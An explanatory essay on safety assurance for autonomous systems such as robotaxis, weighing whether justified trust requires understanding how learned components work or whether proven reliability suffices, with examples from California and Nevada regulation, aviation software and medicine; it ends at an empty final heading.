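# Safety assurance for autonomous systems: how understanding a system relates to justified trust

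## Trust, understanding and assurance: the basic terms

An autonomous system, such as a driverless taxi, delivery drone or hospital robot, is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them without moment-to-moment human direction. Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that such a machine is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have done this work for aircraft and railways for decades. Autonomous systems make it harder because they depend on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Nobody can fully follow how these components produce their outputs, yet companies, regulators and passengers have to decide whether to rely on them.

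One such decision is whether to let a car carry the public with nobody at the wheel. In August 2026 Nevada's transport regulator approved applications from three companies to do this. Tesla may run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, during the first year of its permit, while Waymo and a company called Aviari may run up to 1,000 each (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). Three months later California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) withdrew part of an earlier approval, barring Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The order followed incidents in which the robotaxis drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis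 from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

California's DMV adopted rules in April 2026 that set out in some detail what would justify letting autonomous vehicles carry the public. A manufacturer tests first with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and only then applies for approval. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum as 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, officials approve the application if this evidence satisfies them that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". This standard includes no crash rate or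 other number, so officials have to judge what counts as unreasonable.

### What the officials are judging

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all of the driving, within set conditions. It works in a loop that repeats many times a second. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings, and perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist, a row of cones or the edge of a lane. Prediction software estimates where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning software picks a manoeuvre, such as slowing down and giving the cyclist more room, and control software converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Regulators call this whole job the dynamic driving task. The definition in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)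 excludes strategic choices such as the destination and timing of the trip.

The "set conditions" are called the operational design domain, which covers the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. A manufacturer applying under the California DMV deployment rule must declare this domain and list the common conditions, such as fog, black ice or construction zones, in which the car cannot drive itself or cannot do so reliably. It must also certify that the car is incapable of driving itself outside the domain and describe how the car will react if it ends up there, for example by moving out of the traffic lane and stopping.

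Any approval therefore covers a system together with its domain. A company must apply to the DMV again to add a new type of road or a new area, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, and Nevada likewise requires prior approval for any change. The domain can also shrink, as Waymo's did when it lost the freeways. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report from three American workshops, concludes more generally that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and that nobody can settle it once and for all.

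Learned components make the judgement harder. With conventional software, an engineer can start from a written requirement, such as that the car must brake fully when an obstacle comes within a certain distance. The engineer can then find the lines of code that implement it, read them and test them at that distance. A neural network that recognises pedestrians is a very large set of numbers, with no lines of code that set out how to recognise one. Training adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. A reviewer could read all the numbers and still not know whether the network will recognise a person in a rain cape pushing a bicycle.

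Often the written requirement is missing as well. Nobody has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and much traffic law assumes a human reader. Under Rule 163 of Britain's Highway Code, a driver who has overtaken should move back to the left as soon as possible but not cut in, and the distance is left to common sense. Topcu and colleagues called the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verification, which means checking a system against what it is supposed to do. The California DMV acknowledged in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving. It left manufacturers to choose their standards and methods and explain the choice, and it made the particular risks of machine learning a separate heading in the safety case.

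### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. A passenger who falls asleep in the back of a robotaxi trusts it, whatever its crash record. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, the degree to which it deserves to be relied on for a given task. Either can change without the other. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. The passenger list gave no information about the aircraft itself. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2021) points out that such news might well sway the public but was irrelevant to regulators.

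Tate's definition of trustworthiness has three parts: the system dependably does its job well when used correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things when used correctly, and the people meant to work with it dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that occasionally needs a human to take over suddenly after hours of boredom fails the third condition, however well the software drives, because people are very bad at monitoring a task they have no part in. Tate also cites software for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary clinical use.

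When a car has no driver, the third condition still applies, but to other people, such as the remote staff who advise a stuck car, the firefighter who needs it out of the way, and the driver in the next lane. This is presumably why California's rules are detailed enough to specify that a police officer must be able to reach the company's remote staff within 30 seconds.

Justified trust is reliance based on evidence that is good enough for the risk. A week without mishap may be enough to leave a robot vacuum cleaner alone in the living room, but it is nowhere near enough for a lorry on a motorway. California's minimum test mileages also rise with the risk. Before applying for a permit, a maker must complete 10,000 test miles for a low-speed vehicle, 50,000 for an ordinary car and 500,000 in each phase for a heavy lorry.

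Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with a system's actual reliability. If a car drives well on dry city streets but badly in snow, a rider with calibrated trust will relax on dry streets and worry in snow. Tate considers both too much and too little trust harmful, because too much exposes people to a bad system and too little leaves a good one unused.

Justified trust is usually well calibrated, but trust can have either property without the other. Someone who trusts every gadget by temperament may, without any evidence, happen to trust a particular car exactly as much as it deserves. An assessor's trust may be justified by long, honest testing and still be too high because a rare fault never appeared in the tests.

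Tate calls a system "assured" once the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in stated contexts. Whether they have enough confidence depends on whose trust is needed for the decision, how much confidence they require given the risks and benefits, and how much the evidence supports.

In the California case, the DMV must decide whether to trust the car. The state's Public Utilities Commission has separate requirements for robotaxi services, which the new rules don't change, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. The DMV needs enough confidence to rule out an unreasonable risk, and its evidence is the test mileage, the reports of collisions and hard braking, and the safety case. An insurer assessing the same car may accept a risk of injury that a safety regulator would not, so the same evidence can be enough for the insurer but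 not for the regulator.

A system can also be trustworthy without being assured. Tate compares machine learning with the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would carry.

### What there is to understand

Understanding a system means grasping it well enough to explain, predict and correct what it does. Understanding comes in degrees, as philosophers such as Catherine Elgin hold. People can also understand different things about a system, and those who argue about "understanding AI" do not always distinguish them. For example, if a robotaxi drives into a freeway lane that a road crew has closed with cones, understanding why it did so is different from understanding how its driving software works in general.

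Understanding the mechanism would mean knowing how the parts of the system produced that path, for instance whether the perception software missed the cones or the planning software chose the lane even though the cones had been detected. Understanding the behaviour in given conditions would mean knowing what the car generally does at construction zones, by day and by night, with or without knowing why. Understanding how the system fails would mean knowing which layouts of cones cause failures, how bad the results are, and whether any warning comes first. Understanding the evidence would mean knowing how many construction zones the test cars encountered, who counted the errors, and whether the company has changed the software since.

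A person can have one of these without the others. A regular passenger may predict the car's behaviour quite well without knowing how it works. An engineer may have every parameter in the network and still be unable to predict how it will classify an overturned caravan.

The developer is best placed on all four, though its understanding of the mechanism tends to be limited for the learned components, where it knows the design and the training data better than it knows why the system produced a particular output. An independent assessor mostly studies the evidence and the failures. A regulator may not see all the evidence. California DMV officials, for example, decided to require an account of how the evidence supports the safety case rather than the whole body of evidence, which they thought might be "highly technical and voluminous". They may call in outside experts to help with the review.

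Passengers know a driverless car's behaviour from a few rides. Private buyers in California will have to accept an agreement stating that they understand what the car can and cannot do, which is a rather limited kind of understanding. Bystanders haven't read or agreed to anything, but they still need some idea of whether the car will stop. Tate observes that a self-driving car's safety depends heavily on what the drivers around it expect it to do.

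Specialists differ on how much understanding trust requires. In the University of York's *Communications, confidence and trust* (2021), John McDermid, who directed a research programme on assuring autonomy, argued that nobody can know a system is safe without understanding its past actions and their results. He wanted systems to be able to explain their decisions before use, during use and after an accident. Tate gives explanation a smaller role, as one possible component of an assurance case. He considers it valuable when it helps people rely on the system appropriately or raises a stakeholder's confidence in a claim, and operators and regulators will generally need different explanations. The two disagree partly about what has to be understood. McDermid asks about decisions and the reasons behind them, whereas Tate would accept any evidence that supports the claim, though someone has to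 understand that evidence too.

### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the result on its own. Petrol is necessary to start a petrol car but not sufficient, because the car will not start if the battery is flat. Releasing the handbrake on a steep hill is sufficient to get the car moving but not necessary, because the engine could also move it.

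Understanding is necessary for justified trust if nobody could be justified in relying on a system without it. The plausibility of this claim depends on what must be understood and by whom. It is implausible that every passenger must understand how a car works, but much more plausible that someone must understand the evidence. Understanding is sufficient if having it would be enough to justify reliance. An engineer who understands perfectly why a car's brakes fail in the rain has good reason not to rely on the car, so understanding could at most be sufficient for knowing whether to trust a system.

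Most of the reasons people give for trusting autonomous systems come from three practices. One is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. Engineers call it a safety case when that property is safety. California expects makers to keep refining their safety cases throughout the life of the system.

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product or process meets stated requirements. In California's rules, "certify" often has a weaker meaning: the maker itself declares, for example, that it is satisfied from its tests that its cars are safe.

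Field testing means running the system in the conditions it will face and recording what happens. In California, for example, developers of autonomous vehicles test first with a safety driver and then with an empty driver's seat, and they report collisions and hard braking from these tests in their permit applications.

People who agree on these terms can still disagree about what should matter most in a decision like California's or Nevada's. Some think trust requires understanding, so nobody should rely on a machine in traffic unless someone can explain how it works. Others think proven reliability is enough, and would trust a car with a long record of safe driving even if nobody understood its software. Engineers who have given up on explaining the learned part often prefer to trust a guard, a simpler component that monitors the complex one and overrides it when it is about to cross a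 safety limit. Still others think trust should rest on an assurance case, an argument that critics are free to challenge and that justifies reliance only as long as their objections can be answered.

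## The view that trust requires understanding how the system works

Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to explain to the authorities why the flight-control software will not cause a crash. Good test flights help, but they do not replace the explanation. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), both specialists in dependable computing, argue that critical machines in general have earned trust because engineers could explain why they were safe. Engineers cannot give such reasons for learned components, so Bloomfield and Rushby would not let a driverless car's safety depend on those components.

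People who hold this view start from how rarely a critical system may fail. American rules for airliners require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Testing alone cannot show that failures are this rare, because the tests would take far too long. Engineers therefore look for confidence in the design. If they can give good reasons to think that a system contains few or no faults, they can expect it to fail rarely, but to give those reasons they have to understand how it works. The developers of a learned component can report that it performed well on a large set of examples and hope that it will do equally well on similar ones, but they have no strong method to guarantee this.

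Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, had earlier worked out what examining the design adds. Let p be the engineers' confidence that the system has no critical fault, and let q be the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does have a fault. The probability of completing n flights without a failure is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but the first stays the same. If a careful examination justifies setting p at 0.9, the probability of completing a hundred million flights without failure is at least 0.9, even if a hidden fault would almost certainly have caused a failure by then. Assessors who know nothing about the design can rely only on the shrinking term. But a p of 0.9 is not enough by itself. Rushby points out that regulators who approved ten types of aircraft at that level should expect one to have a fault,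 so further confidence has to come from test flights and experience in service.

### Hazards, requirements and three checks

To illustrate the classical way of getting such confidence, suppose engineers are designing a door interlock, which keeps a driverless bus still while people get on and off.

The engineers begin with hazard analysis, a search for circumstances that could lead to harm. In one common method, HAZOP, they consider what would happen if each signal in the design were late, wrong or absent. If the wire from the door switch breaks, for example, the controller might treat the missing signal as "door closed" and let the bus leave. The engineers therefore change the design so that a missing signal means "open". But now a loose wire could make the bus brake hard in moving traffic, so they have to repeat the analysis with the new design. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that even the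 best methods of hazard analysis are imperfect and depend on the skill of the people using them.

After a few rounds, the engineers have requirements that state what the system must bring about in the world, but not how. Their first attempt might be that the bus must not move while the door is open. They validate it by asking whether a bus that met this requirement would be safe. It would not, because somebody's coat could be caught in the closed door, so they extend the requirement to cover anything trapped in the door.

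The next step is a specification, which describes how the system will meet the requirement. Here, the controller powers the motor only when the door switch reads "closed" and a pressure strip on the door's edge reads "clear". After engineers build the controller, they must still make three checks, called intent, correctness and innocuity. The names come from the Overarching Properties, a short set of conditions for approving aircraft equipment. A working group that grew out of a workshop sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote them, and *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains them.

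Intent means that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. The bus specification does not meet this condition, because a bus without motor power can still roll down a hill, so the controller must also hold the brake.

A finished system is correct if it does what its specification says under all foreseeable operating conditions. The switch and the strip each have two possible readings, and only one of the four combinations may release the bus. A reviewer can read the code and test all four, then repeat the tests with a broken wire or a low battery.

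Innocuity means that nothing in the system beyond what the specification calls for can do harm. The controller might include a maintenance mode in which mechanics can move the bus with its door open. The engineers must remove this mode or show that it cannot turn on while the bus is in service. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that needs only a few trigonometric functions but includes the whole library that contains them.

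Suppose the engineers replace the switch and the strip with a camera and a neural network trained to judge whether the doorway is clear. The hazards and the requirement stay much the same, and the engineers can still analyse them. The first problem is intent, because nobody can completely specify what a person in a doorway looks like. Instead, the developers have a collection of labelled images, which they cannot show to be complete. It may have no images of a crouching child or of someone holding an open umbrella.

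This makes correctness harder to establish, because a reviewer has no full specification to check the network against and can only test it on more images.

As for innocuity, training adjusts all of a network's numbers together, so unwanted behaviour is not in a separate part, like a maintenance mode, that engineers can find and remove. If most of the pictures of empty doorways came from one depot with a yellow kerb, the network may have learned to treat yellow paint as a sign that nobody is there, even though no engineer wrote that rule.

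Engineers who have applied the three checks to real networks report mixed results. In *From Skepticism to Understanding*, Daw and Holloway describe a network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Its assessors could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because of doubts about how representative the data were. They established innocuity, which is presumably easier to establish for a component that only reports on a battery than for one that decides when a bus may leave.

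### How much understanding the argument needs

Bloomfield and Rushby required "near-complete understanding of the behavior of critical components" in the abstract of the first version of their report, published in July 2024. By June 2025 they had changed this to "thorough understanding of the internal design and operation" of those components and of how they interact.

The new wording somewhat lowers the amount of understanding required. Near-complete understanding leaves almost no room for gaps, whereas engineers can understand a system thoroughly and still have a list of things they don't know about it. The later abstract also ties the requirement to cases that call for very high confidence. In the body of that version, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some less dangerous applications may need only modest confidence, which statistically valid testing might provide. On this reading, understanding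 is necessary when the stakes are highest, but not for every kind of justified trust.

In another respect the new wording is stricter. Someone who had mapped a component's behaviour without looking inside it could claim to understand the behaviour, but not the internal design. The paper also keeps the phrase "near-complete" in its account of classical engineering and in its conclusion, so the revision seems to have softened the summary more than the underlying view.

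Whether driverless cars count among the highest-stakes systems depends on how safe they have to be. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would be satisfied with cars that are only as safe as human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although traffic there kills about 3,200 people a year. In 2024 they called it "widely accepted" that driverless cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and in 2025 they called it "plausible". Such a target puts cars in the same class as airliners, where the argument for understanding applies in full. The argument is weaker for anyone who would accept a car twice as safe as a human driver, and California's standard of "unreasonable risk" does not settle how safe the cars must be.

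The historical part of the argument also has a gap. Makers of aircraft software follow guidelines called DO-178C, which list 71 objectives for the most critical programs. People independent of the developers must check 33 of these objectives. Rushby wrote in 2017 that nobody had traced an aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development. He also conceded that nobody had a good understanding of why the guidelines work or a rationale for the choice of objectives, which committees had settled on in meetings and by adapting earlier versions.

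Other aviation practices could explain part of the industry's safety record. Investigators look into every accident and incident, and the FAA orders repairs or, in extreme cases, grounds a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 Max in 2019. The record therefore does not show how much of the safety came from understanding the software and how much from catching problems early. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that investigators also need to understand a system to find and correct its faults. An engineer can find and add the missing brake command if the bus controller lets the bus roll. When the network misses a crouching child, the developers can add pictures of crouching children and train it again, but they cannot point to the fault and show that it is gone.

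### What it means to understand a system

In this argument, understanding is whatever engineers need to carry out the checks. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) examines more closely what understanding consists of, and considers the people who approve a system as well as those who build it. He takes his account from the philosopher Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* (2017).

Elgin describes understanding as a grasp of a topic, which includes being able to use what one knows. An official who can recite a car's stopping distances but cannot say how worn tyres would change them has information but little understanding.

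For Elgin, a person who understands something has an account of it whose parts support one another, though not all of them have to be literally true. To work out a safe following distance, an engineer might treat a car as a solid block with the same grip at every wheel. No car is like that. The model is true enough for working out the distance, but not for predicting a skid. Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". She does not see them as stopgaps, because leaving things out often makes the important structure visible.

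An account can be coherent and still be wrong, so it also has to be supported by evidence. Elgin gives the example of a swatch in a fabric catalogue, which can show a customer the colour of the cloth because it has that colour itself. Similarly, a braking test on a wet road can show how a car brakes in the rain, as long as the tyres and road surface are like those in service.

Finally, people who understand something stay ready to revise their account of it. A crash that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss in another context shows the danger of not doing so. In January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew earlier models of the 737, in which cabin smoke would have indicated a problem with the right engine, so they shut that engine down. Their explanation was coherent and would have been correct for an older aircraft,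 but they kept to it even though several instruments correctly indicated the left engine, as did the passengers and flight attendants. The damaged engine then failed, and the plane crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand a complex thing in detail until somebody asks them to explain it step by step. Many people would say they know how a zip works, and then find they cannot explain what the slider does to the teeth. Bloomfield worries that the same happens to people who review safety documents. A fluent and consistent document feels easy to understand, and software can now produce such documents faster than anyone can think them through.

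Bloomfield proposes two documents of a different kind. One, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough to make a particular decision. It would list the simplifications the decision depends on, the evidence that ties them to the real system, the remaining doubts, and what would make people reconsider. He would write it in the format of Assurance 2.0, a method he developed with Rushby for building and challenging safety arguments.

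In a Personal Understanding Statement, each developer and decision maker states, with evidence, what they understand about the system's behaviour, the evidence for and against it, and the remaining doubts, and why this understanding is sufficient for the decision. For instance, an official deciding whether robotaxis may use freeways might have to explain what the cars do when they reach a lane closed by cones, which tests support this, and what kind of incident would change the official's mind.

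Someone under the illusion of explanatory depth could write a very confident statement, so Bloomfield suggests testing the reviewers themselves. They might receive a plausible but flawed machine-written argument, to see if they notice the flaw. They might also have to retell a formal argument as a plain narrative, or defend it without the software that helped them read it.

Bloomfield calls the work preliminary, with use cases and trials still to come, so there is no evidence yet that either document leads to better decisions. The documents could also become two more forms to fill in. He began by complaining that safety work has drifted towards producing paperwork, and his proposal adds more, though for a different purpose.

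### Understanding the mechanism or understanding the evidence

Building on a principle of Britain's nuclear regulator, Bloomfield holds that decision makers should understand the risks well enough to make a valid decision and accept responsibility for it. A decision maker could write a good Personal Understanding Statement without explaining how the numbers inside a neural network produce its output. Bloomfield and Rushby made a different demand of engineers, who had to understand the inside of every critical component.

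In a thought experiment, Holloway imagines an oracle called Quinn, who is never wrong. If Quinn says that an automatic landing system is suitable for an aircraft, an official can approve it without knowing how it works, who built it or even which regulations apply. Understanding the system would add nothing to the official's justification. Because no such oracle exists, Holloway concludes that officials need insight into how a product was developed. They need it to find out whether the product is safe, so some other way of finding out could in principle replace it.

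This works for at least one kind of learned component. Airliners carry systems that warn pilots of a possible collision and tell them how to avoid it. For a new generation of these systems, engineers have calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in tables, but the tables are too big for the computers on board. A neural network trained to imitate a table takes up much less memory but gets some entries wrong. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) ran such networks on every entry and stored corrections for the wrong answers in a small second table that overrides the network. In the best designs, the network alone was right at least 97% of the time, and the network and second table together matched the original table on every entry. For horizontal manoeuvres, the two together were almost a thousand times smaller than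 the original.

The researchers established correctness by checking every case, just as a reviewer can try all four combinations for the bus door, so nobody had to explain how the network arrives at its advice. They could even make a bad network safe this way, though it would need a larger table of corrections.

However, the method requires a complete specification in the form of a table, and it covers only the grid of situations in that table, not the space between them. The researchers also used simplified systems. In the horizontal one, both aircraft always fly at the same fixed speed. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full systems have up to 10,000 times as many situations. Somebody also still has to judge whether the advice in the original table is good, because comparing the network with the table can't establish that.

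There is no table of all possible images for the camera above the bus door. Mathematical tools can prove some properties of neural networks, but Christensen and colleagues report that the computation one leading tool requires grows exponentially with the size of the network. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument therefore still mostly applies to perception, the part of a driverless car that is hardest to build without machine learning. They propose putting simpler, well-understood guards around the learned part.

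Understanding the mechanism is not always necessary, since an exhaustive check can take its place. Cases in which nobody needs to understand the hazards, the evidence and its limits are much harder to find. Even with the collision-avoidance network, someone has to know that the check covered only the points on a grid.

The two kinds of understanding overlap, though. Knowing how a system works matters most when people want to extend the evidence to conditions that nobody has tested. If a robotaxi has done well in sunny Las Vegas, for example, knowing what its perception software responds to would greatly help an assessor judge whether that record is relevant to fog in San Francisco. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point when they write that a good operating record needs support from arguments that the future system and its surroundings will behave like those of the past.

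### Nobody understands a whole airliner

No single person fully understands a modern airliner. Thousands of people design its engines, hydraulics and software, and most of them know little about one another's work. A critic may ask why a driverless car should have to meet a higher standard if passengers can reasonably trust an aircraft that nobody fully understands.

Defenders of the requirement can reply that a group can collectively understand a machine. Engineers design for this by keeping the safety-critical parts small, separating them from the rest (a practice called partitioning), and documenting what each part does and the assumptions it relies on about the others. The person responsible for the whole aircraft needs to know what the brakes will do when the pilot presses the pedal, but can leave the seals in the brake cylinders to a specialist. An assurance case then records how the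 specialists' claims together support the claim that the aircraft is safe.

The weak points are the interactions between parts. Bloomfield and Rushby list a series of disasters, from Three Mile Island to the 737 Max, caused wholly or partly by interactions that nobody had anticipated. On the 737 Max, a faulty sensor reading led a program called MCAS, which was working as specified, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Each specialist may understand one part well while nobody understands the combination, and each team may assume that another has examined it. Bloomfield recognises that an Understanding Basis would have to show how understanding is spread across roles and organisations, but he has only sketched how it might do so.

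Even where shared understanding works, it does more to explain failures in aircraft than in driverless cars. If a valve in an airliner opens at the wrong moment, the airline can ask the manufacturer, which can ask the supplier, and eventually someone can explain what happened. If a robotaxi's neural network fails to recognise a row of cones, even the people who trained it may not know why.

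## The view that proven reliability is enough

Someone who remembers locking the front door is usually justified in believing that it is locked, even with no idea how the brain stores memories. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained such cases in 1979 with a theory called process reliabilism. In his view, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. If something similar holds for machines, people could be justified in relying on a robotaxi because it nearly always recognises a row of cones, even though nobody can explain how its neural network does so.

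Goldman compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but that is no reason to expect another. If a reliable machine made a good cup today and is still available tomorrow, the next cup will probably be good too.

He did not require people to know that the process behind their belief is reliable. That is too lenient for a regulator, who has to show the public why a car deserves approval. Durán and Formanek added a requirement in *Grounds for trust* (2019), which adapts the theory to computer simulations under the name computational reliabilism. Researchers may believe the results of a reliable simulation without following every step of the calculation, but they must give reasons for trusting the methods they used to check it. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may begin by scattering households at random.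 If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, however good the rest of the simulation is. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

### Looking outside the algorithm

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning by contrasting two definitions of justification. Defenders of transparency hold that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if somebody has shown how the algorithm arrived at it and the person has reason to think this account is correct. On Durán's definition, the person is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable algorithm, one whose outputs are true most of the time. Its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it using what he calls reliability indicators.

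Suppose a robotaxi's software reports that the lane ahead is open. A defender of transparency would want to know which features of the camera image led to that report. A reliabilist would ask how often such reports are right, how the developers tested them, and whether competent outsiders accept the tests.

People already rely on weather forecasts without understanding how they are made. *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weather service's data justify taking an umbrella even for someone who knows no meteorology. Justification also comes in degrees. Croaking frogs are some evidence of rain, but the weather service's data are better evidence.

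The theory needs some adjustment before it fits cars. Durán writes about scientific algorithms, whose outputs are claims that can be true or false. A car's outputs are actions, so "true" has to become something like "safe". "Most of the time" is also far too weak a standard, because a car that stopped for pedestrians only most of the time would soon kill somebody. The acceptable failure rate must be based on the size of the risk, and reliabilism does not specify that rate.

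### Three types of indicator

Durán's first type of indicator is technical performance. It includes accuracy and error rates, but also how developers collected their data, how well the system copes with unfamiliar data, whether similar methods have worked before, and past failures. For example, software faults caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no independent safety mechanism to prevent an overdose. Durán considers each of these facts an indicator that the machine was unreliable.

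The next type, scientific practice, concerns how an algorithm connects to established knowledge. Developers of a driverless car might draw on what engineers know about tyre grip and what psychologists know about how children behave near roads. This type also includes the knowledge of experts who choose the data, set up the training and recognise where the system will not work.

The remaining type is acceptance by competent communities, which Durán illustrates with a drug search. Researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to look for existing medicines that might help against COVID-19, and it proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other doctors objected that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses such as herpes, which would be especially dangerous for people with poor immunity. The researchers largely agreed and continued testing. The system was technically sound and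 built on good science, but doctors needed this debate to establish when they could rely on its proposal.

Durán offers no formula for combining the indicators. He accepts that they can conflict, that their weight depends on the context, and that new ones may replace old ones. An official therefore faces a difficult decision if a car has excellent test results but independent experts still distrust it.

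He also treats reliability as a propensity, a tendency to give good results across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A track record covers only what has already happened. A smoke alarm in a house that has never had a fire may have no recorded failures, but nobody knows whether it works. There is good reason to expect a new alarm from a well-tested production line to go off in a fire, even though it has no record of its own.

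A good record is therefore evidence of reliability, but not all there is to it. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply the same idea to people who make predictions with the help of AI. They count a team's past successes as one indicator among several, and also consider whether its performance stays stable when the software changes. Reliability as a propensity allows for occasional errors, but if failures persist, the reliabilist has to conclude that the system is not reliable.

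### A face classifier that scored too well

Durán's main example of accuracy without justification is a network that sorted people into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. Wu and Zhang (2016) built the network and defended their study in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They used ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men, of whom 730 were convicted criminals or wanted suspects. The network classified 89.51% of the photos correctly. Durán's figure of about 95% is instead the chance that the network would rate a randomly chosen criminal as more criminal-looking than a randomly chosen man from the other group.

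To check their results, Wu and Zhang labelled the photos at random. Accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as proof that the network had not merely memorised its examples. When they added visual noise to hide traces left by different cameras, the network was still right almost 77% of the time. They also named features that distinguished the two groups, such as a more curved upper lip and slightly closer eyes among the criminals.

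An explanation that mentions lips and eyes may correctly describe how the network works, but it gives no reason to think that a man with a curved lip is a criminal. Durán concludes that neither transparency nor accuracy helps here. His own theory can reject the network's classifications because they have no basis in research on crime, and because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, which a face does not reveal.

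Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) give a simpler explanation in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*. The criminals' photos came from the police and the others from the internet, so any consistent difference between the two sources would have been enough to separate the groups. To show how easily this happens, Bowyer and colleagues trained a basic classifier on American police mugshots and a public collection of ordinary face photos, and it scored 95.86%. When they tried it on 689 photos from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, it labelled 63% criminal.

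If this diagnosis is right, the example doesn't quite show what Durán thinks it does, because the network was probably never accurate at recognising criminals, only at telling two collections of photos apart. Someone who trusts performance alone could reply that a better test would have exposed this. But people need a reason to suspect the test, and here the reason was their knowledge that crime doesn't show in a face, without which a score of almost 90% would have looked like a discovery.

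Durán and colleagues accept a different use of neural networks on faces, in which forensic experts compare a suspect's photo with an image from a security camera. Nobody can fully explain these networks either, but scientists have long known that faces carry information about identity, experts can test the software under conditions like those of the case, and trained practitioners interpret the result.

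### Drugs without a known mechanism

Doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood in people with bipolar disorder. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used this history to defend opaque medical software. If doctors may prescribe lithium because studies show it helps, he argued, they may also use a diagnostic program that has proved accurate in careful tests. *Putting explainable AI in context*, a paper by Theunissen and Browning, quotes his warning that patients suffer when people value explanations above "careful, empirical validation".

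A plausible explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the disease from returning. The theory was easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was wrong and that many women had had needlessly drastic operations.

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, takes the lithium argument seriously but replies that doctors owe patients an explanation as part of respectful care, even when the software is reliable. It is less clear that taxi passengers are owed one, since they want to arrive safely and few would feel disrespected if nobody explained the braking.

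Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, raises an objection that applies more directly to cars. A drug's mechanism stays the same whether or not anyone knows it, but some medical software keeps changing as new data arrive. A reliabilist can answer that the evidence applies only to the version tested, so developers must either freeze the software or retest it after a change. Stier doubts that freezing is enough, since a fixed program may still receive kinds of data it was never tested on.

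*Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, adds that a black box can fail silently when doctors use it on a new population, and that people may be unable to repair it. The reliabilist reply is to test the system on the new population first. Drug approval works this way, since regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses, much as they approve a driverless car for a particular operational design domain. But testing reveals a failure and doesn't repair it, so a developer may still need some understanding of the mechanism even if a user does not.

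### Licensing a driver, licensing a fleet

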